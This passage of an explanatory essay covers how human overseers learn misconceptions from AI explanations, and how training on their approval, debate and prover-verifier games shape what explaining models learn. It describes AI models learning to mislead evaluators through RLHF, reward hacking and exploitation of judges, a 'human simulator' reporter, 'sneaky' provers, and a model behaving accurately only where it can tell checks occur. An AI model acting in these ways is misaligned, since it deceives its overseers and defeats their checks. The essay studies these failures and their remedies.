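| The same, but after people had made their own choice | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation alone | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

People learned significantly more from the AI than from simple feedback only when the AI gave no recommendation and they had to work out the answer from its explanation. The result held in a replication with new participants. The explanation also helped people answer the current question, so they did not have to give up accuracy to learn.

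No experiment directly compared explanations with and without a recommendation. The third experiment also recruited mostly paid workers, while the first two recruited mostly volunteers. The replication used only volunteers, which makes this difference in recruitment a less likely cause of the results. The display also drew more attention to the explanation when there was no recommendation. Because the AI was never wrong, the experiments could not measure over-reliance.

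Overseers must eventually see the proposal they are judging, but they can see the explanation first and write down what they think it implies. This takes time. A more serious problem is that people who reason from a misleading explanation will learn it more thoroughly. A hospital that made its panel work from the pipe analogy alone might only strengthen the misconception, so it should check and correct the explanation first.

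### Correcting a belief that has already formed

A refutation text states the misconception, says it is wrong, and gives the correct explanation. One for the clinic manager could read: "You may think that `backup` still contains the appointments the script deleted. It doesn't. `backup` and `appointments` are two names for the same list, so deleting Bea from one deletes her from both. To keep the old list, the script must copy it before deleting anything."

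An ordinary correction might contain only the third sentence. The manager could read it and agree without noticing that it conflicts with what they believe. A refutation states the false belief next to the correction, which should help if corrected beliefs return because people never connected them with the correction. Unlike the correction in the warehouse experiment, it also supplies a replacement for the false belief.

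*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (2025) combined 294 results from 111 samples of people. Refutation texts did significantly better than texts that did not refute the misconception. None of the 26 study and participant features examined made the advantage clearly larger or smaller. This is the broadest evidence for any of these remedies, though it concerns misconceptions about science rather than beliefs people acquired from an AI.

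In one experiment, readers of refutation texts were less likely to endorse the misconceptions both immediately and two weeks later. Other researchers have found that such readers also use the corrected idea more successfully in new situations. But refutation texts don't always work better than standard ones. In a medical education experiment, scores rose from 36.3% to 58.8% among 80 people who read a refutation text, and from 34.3% to 57.1% among 81 people who read a standard one.

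A refutation takes only a few extra sentences, but someone has to know which misconception to refute. Overseers who are confident in a misconception can still correct it. Trattner cites evidence that when feedback contradicts people's answers, they correct the ones they were confident in especially well.

### What people remember from checking the AI's work

Every remedy so far depends on what overseers take away from a session. Trattner's Verification Learning Theory, published in October 2026, proposes that people learn to judge claims mainly through the checks they make themselves. To make a check, an overseer must try to apply a rule to the evidence before reading the explanation, rather than copy a correct verdict. For example, the overseer might ask whether a trial studied the kind of patient in question.

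According to the theory, people check less when they think the AI is reliable, and their estimate of its reliability changes with experience:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) / (κ + verdicts seen)

Here κ is the weight a person gives the stated figure, measured in verdicts. Suppose a panel member hears that the AI is right 80% of the time and gives this the weight of ten verdicts. After 20 correct verdicts, the member's estimate rises to (8 + 20)/30, or 93%. A warning given once would therefore wear off, and the hospital would have to repeat it.

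Some tasks require people to check the AI's proposal. If the panel is asked "Is this proposal right?", it can copy the AI's verdict, but that verdict doesn't contain the answer to "Which change in this patient's record would make the proposal wrong?" The theory predicts that people will learn more from the second kind of question, and that a warning will add nothing once the question requires a check.

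Earlier experiments by other researchers support parts of this. People monitor an automated aid less when it has proved reliable, and those who have seen it fail check it more than those who have only been told it can. People generally learn more from working out an answer than from being given it, and they retain what they learn longer when practice is spread over time.

Nobody has tested the theory's claim that a check teaches the same amount whatever prompted it. In Trattner's simulations, questions that required a check improved unaided accuracy three months later by a median of 5.8 percentage points, and a stated error rate improved it by 2.4. Trattner estimates that a test on real people would need about 530 per group to show that a warning makes less than two points' difference once a check is required.

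The theory also covers only practice in which people get a correct explanation from another source after every answer, and Trattner explicitly excludes everyday oversight. It is therefore more relevant to training the panel on old cases with known outcomes than to the panel's daily work. Even for that training, the argument for using questions that require a check depends mostly on the older research.

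### Rewriting the pipe explanation

Suppose the hospital's AI gives the lay panel this explanation:

> Blood vessels work like household pipes. Less fluid gets through a narrow pipe than a wide one. This patient's vessels are narrow, so I recommend a drug that widens them.

The hospital holds back the last sentence and rewrites the rest.

| New text | Purpose | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Of this system's proposals for patients with stiff arteries, 20% have been wrong. | Warns about a particular kind of case | 13 |
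| Less blood gets through a narrow vessel than a wide one, as with household pipes. | Keeps what the analogy gets right | 15 |
| You may conclude that only width matters. That is wrong. Pipes are rigid, but healthy arteries stretch at each heartbeat and spring back, which keeps blood moving between beats. | Refutes the likely mistake | 29 |
| If you puff into a balloon that has a small hole, air keeps coming out between puffs for the same reason. | Adds an analogy for what pipes lack | 21 |
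| Unlike an old balloon, an ageing artery gets stiffer, not slacker. The heart then has to push harder. | Corrects the new analogy | 18 |
| These comparisons cannot tell you whether this patient's arteries are stiff. Check the stiffness measurement in the record. If there is none, ask a specialist. | States the scope and says where to find what is missing | 25 |
| Before you see the proposal, write down whether stiffness could matter for this patient, and what in the record tells you. | Requires a check | 21 |

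The panel then reads the recommendation. The explanation has grown from 30 words to 155, which adds about 40 seconds of reading at 200 words a minute. Members need to read the general parts only once, but they must read the last two rows for every patient. If each written answer takes 30 seconds, each member needs about an hour and a quarter more to review 100 proposals. The hospital also needs a stiffness measurement for each patient and a specialist for the cases that lack one.

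Nobody has tested this combination, and the panel might start to worry about stiffness in patients for whom only width matters. In the original caseload, width decides 80 cases out of 100, so each percentage point of accuracy lost on those cancels four points gained on the other 20. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% on flexibility cases but falls from 95% to 92% on width cases, overall accuracy rises only from 84% to 85.6%. Once the hospital treats more elderly patients and half of the cases depend on flexibility, the same changes raise overall accuracy from 67.5% to 76%.

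## Using overseers' verdicts to train the explaining model

If a developer uses the hospital panel's verdicts to train the AI that writes explanations for the panel, the AI can learn the panel's misconceptions. It might even return to something closer to the original pipe explanation, since panel members may find that shorter, more familiar version easier to approve than the rewritten one.

### How approval can make explanations worse

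The feedback loop has four steps:

1. The AI writes explanations for many cases. Some mention that arteries stretch, while others treat them as pipes.
2. The panel approves or rejects each one. Members who think of blood vessels as pipes approve the pipe version more often.
3. The developer trains the model to write more explanations like the approved ones.
4. The next explanations fit the pipe picture better. They confirm it for current members and teach it to new ones, whose verdicts go into the next round of training.

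The AI does not need to intend to deceive anyone, because training makes whatever the panel approves more common.

Suppose an accurate explanation wins approval 60% of the time and a familiar but wrong one 70%. At first, 80 of every 100 explanations are accurate. In a simple form of training, the developer keeps only the approved explanations and trains the model to imitate them. The panel approves 48 of the 80 accurate ones and 14 of the 20 wrong ones, so the share of wrong explanations rises from 20% to 14/62, or 22.6%. Each round multiplies the ratio of wrong to accurate explanations by 70/60:

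wrong / accurate after n rounds = (20 / 80) × (70 / 60)ⁿ

| Rounds of training | Accurate explanations | Explanations approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 62.0% |
| 5 | 64.9% | 63.5% |
| 10 | 46.1% | 65.4% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 68.5% |
| 30 | 3.8% | 69.6% |

A developer who tracked only approval would see steady improvement. Other training methods work at different speeds, and many limit how much the model can change, but they push it in the same direction.

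Random mistakes by overseers would be less harmful. Overseers who can recognize accurate explanations but sometimes press the wrong button will still approve accurate explanations more often than inaccurate ones, so training will improve the explanations, but more slowly.

The approval rates in the example could come from 120 overseers, 90 of whom have the misconception. Those 90 approve 50% of accurate explanations and 90% of familiar ones, while the other 30 approve 90% of accurate explanations and 10% of familiar ones. If the hospital corrected the misconception in ten of the 90, overseers would approve both kinds of explanation equally often. If it corrected one more overseer's misconception, accurate explanations would start to spread. A small change in what overseers understand can therefore reverse what the model learns, in either direction.

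### Two models that can earn the same reward

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect problems even if overseers make no mistakes during training. In its example, an AI protects a diamond by operating security equipment in ways too complicated for people to follow. The AI predicts what a camera will show, and people judge each plan from the predicted video. A plan that replaced the diamond with a fake could look perfectly good.

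To find out what is really happening, the developers train a part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- A *direct translator* takes what the AI has worked out about the room and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

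If people label only cases that they fully understand, the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only in cases that people can't judge, where the developers most need an honest answer. If people mislabel some of these cases, the simulator earns more reward because it reproduces their mistakes.

Suppose the hospital asks its AI whether each of 100 proposals is safe, and rewards it for agreeing with the panel, which is right about 84 of them. A translator that was always right would agree with the panel 84 times, but a perfect simulator of the panel would agree 100 times. The hospital could instead train the AI only on cases that depend on the width of a vessel, using specialists' verdicts. Both the translator and the simulator would then score 100%, but the simulator would later give wrong answers about patients with stiff arteries.

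This argument shows that a training method could fail, but not how often. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case and reject a method if they can describe one plausible way for it to go wrong. They say it is not obvious which reporter the training would produce.

It is also hard to rule out the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict, or depend more on the AI's internal state. A simulator could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video.

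### When people judged the answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training from human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing to people, using small models that are now well out of date. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, with the passage available. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

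| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, learned from general preferences between chatbot answers | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, based on two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

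Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely improved. The researchers calculated the false acceptance rate using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in that rate isn't due to the model getting different questions wrong.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result either. The readers used their full three minutes before and after the model's training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, the models improved and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. This suggests that the problem was a reward that didn't match the truth, not training in general.

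For reading, the rewards came from reward models rather than directly from the people in the experiment. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in a larger set. That reward's correlation with people's verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63). But it is not very surprising that a model rewarded for passing easy tests learns to write programs that pass them, so the reading results are better evidence.

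The evaluators were also short of time, and nobody tested whether they already had a misconception or acquired one. The experiment supports the claim that training can find what evaluators miss, but not the rest of the loop.

Looking for deliberate deception might not reveal the problem. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that examines a model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs written by a model trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on programs written by their own model.

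### Misunderstandings that the AI remembers

An AI can also echo an overseer's misconception without further training. Some assistants store notes about each user and consult them in later conversations. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three such memory systems with simulated users. In each conversation, a user expressed a plausible misconception and an AI assistant replied. A model then answered a related question in a new session. For questions the model answered correctly without notes, the researchers counted how often it switched to the answer matching the user's misconception when it had the notes.

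| How GPT-5.2 received the earlier conversation | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The results for science and medicine are more relevant to overseers, since a misconception about the heart is more like a scientific mistake than a moral one. The effect in those fields was small, although it might grow if an overseer repeated the same mistake over many conversations.

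The main cause seems to be that the notes record what the user said but often omit the assistant's correction. On the moral dilemmas, models using Mem0's notes switched in 43.7% of cases when the assistant had supported the user's mistaken view and in 42.1% when the assistant had criticized that view. The figure fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism. Notes about a user's correct beliefs led models to the right answer on about 40% of the science and medicine questions they had first got wrong.

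Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by having the system store the assistant's replies as well, or a summary of the whole conversation. Overseers can also help by restating corrections. If the agent corrects the clinic manager's belief that `backup` is a separate copy, the manager should reply with the corrected version ("so deleting Bea from one list deletes her from both"), and the clinic should then check that the stored notes contain it.

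### Training for explanations that a weaker reader can check

Approval is a poor reward because an explanation can earn it without being right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, also rewarded correctness. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged them. Each round had two stages:

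1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples that the prover had written earlier.
2. The prover practised two roles. In its helpful role it earned a reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role for solutions that were incorrect and convinced the verifier.

The sneaky solutions exposed the verifier's weaknesses, and the verifier could learn from those solutions in the next round. Under a rule like the helpful prover's, the explaining model would gain nothing by writing a familiar but wrong explanation, even if 70% of overseers approved it.

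The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to judge and eventually largely unintelligible. After the prover-verifier game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the original model. But it solved fewer than the prover trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

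This is encouraging evidence that training against a small model can make text easier for people to check, at least in school mathematics. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked, but training became unstable with a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. In a pilot study with design flaws, people also found the sneaky solutions harder to catch in later rounds. Because one model played both roles, an organisation using this method would have to make sure that output from the sneaky role never reached its overseers.

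The method also needs cases with known answers. The hospital could use old cases with known outcomes, but might have few that involve stiff arteries.

More recently, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how useful a strong model's reasoning is to a weaker one in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They gave weak models progressively longer portions of a reasoning trace, starting from the beginning, and recorded how often the models reached the right answer at each point. The trace's *transfer utility* is the average of these success rates. For example, if a weak model were right 30% of the time after a quarter of the trace, 50% after half, 70% after three-quarters and 90% at the end, the average would be 60%.

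They collected about 84,000 traces from 12 models. More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, but the relationship was fairly weak (a correlation of −0.39). According to the abstract, the best-performing models ranked lowest for transfer utility. That is roughly true of GPT-OSS-120B, which was the most accurate and came 11th, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy and came first and third for transfer utility. A developer may therefore not have to give up accuracy to get useful traces.

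Traces with high transfer utility also helped weak models identify wrong answers in mathematics. This didn't hold for graduate-level science questions, perhaps because checking the answers requires facts that the trace doesn't supply. A lay panel judging medical treatments is in a similar position, so clear reasoning alone may not be enough for it to catch wrong answers.

The researchers also scored traces with three existing reward models. Among problems that every model had solved, the scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility. Training with such a reward model would therefore do little to encourage reasoning that a weaker reader can follow. No people took part in these tests, and what helps a small language model may not help a panel member.

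### Debate as a training signal

A developer can also reward an explanation according to whether a judge still accepts it after hearing a critic. Elasky and colleagues measured how good such a reward would be, without training a model on it. In the three pairings of models where the critic helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than it did without the critic, and rejected right ones about as often. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later version of their results, adds a mathematics test and reports that debate helps only if the judge is already capable enough.

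Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting wrong answers is the more serious error, because it teaches the model flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. But training depends on how the rewards for accurate and wrong explanations compare. In the example where overseers approve 60% of accurate explanations and 70% of wrong ones, accurate explanations would earn more reward on average if approval of the wrong ones fell to 55% or if approval of the accurate ones rose to 75%.

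The earlier paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had shown that training debaters could make judges more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked whether debate also improves the model's own answers. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters.) They trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution, while in the other, the model being trained also played a critic. If a share r of the judge's votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

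Without a critic, the judge accepted more and more solutions while the model's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, much as in the approval loop. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. A model trained directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

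The stable accuracy matters more than the two extra points because, when nobody knows the right answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training in time. The study compared only four training runs with debate and three without, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the difference in peak accuracy is.

Debaters can also learn to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques because the critic otherwise soon won almost every time. They think that, with current models, debate training probably teaches debaters to exploit the judge by default unless the developer restricts them. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

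Telling the critic to be honest did not prevent this. In most runs, its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end. Its reward was higher when the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct.

Three further results from Kenton and colleagues bear on overseers with a misconception:

- Learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses apply to many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. A misconception about blood vessels could similarly make one style of explanation persuasive for many patients.
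- In a preliminary test, the model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions, as raters usually do in training from human feedback, instead of judging one.
- When the researchers trained a critic on the right answers, it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but made slow progress at convincing the judge. They don't know whether the judge was too inconsistent or too stubborn.

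All of these debate experiments used models as judges, and people may respond differently. When Carro and colleagues gave the same kind of debates to people and models, people became more accurate, but the results for models were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. A hospital therefore can't assume that a reward based on its panel's verdicts after a debate would work as well or as badly as one based on a model's verdicts.

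### Adding specialists' verdicts to the reward

If the hospital wants to train on its panel's verdicts, it could have specialists check a random sample of explanations and use their verdicts instead of the panel's for that sample. Suppose they check a share q of the explanations, approve every accurate one and reject every wrong one. The average approval rates become

accurate: 0.6(1 − q) + q

wrong: 0.7(1 − q)

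Accurate explanations do better than familiar ones once specialists check more than about 9% of cases. But if every overseer had the misconception and approved 50% of accurate explanations and 90% of familiar ones, specialists would have to check more than about 29%. The sample must be random and unpredictable, because a model that could tell which cases specialists check might learn to be accurate only in those.

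Specialists could use the same checks to find out whether the loop has started. In the table of training rounds, accuracy falls from 80% to about 65% after five rounds, while approval rises by only 1.5 points. If specialists checked about 135 explanations before training and another 135 after the fifth round, they would have an 80% chance of detecting this fall.
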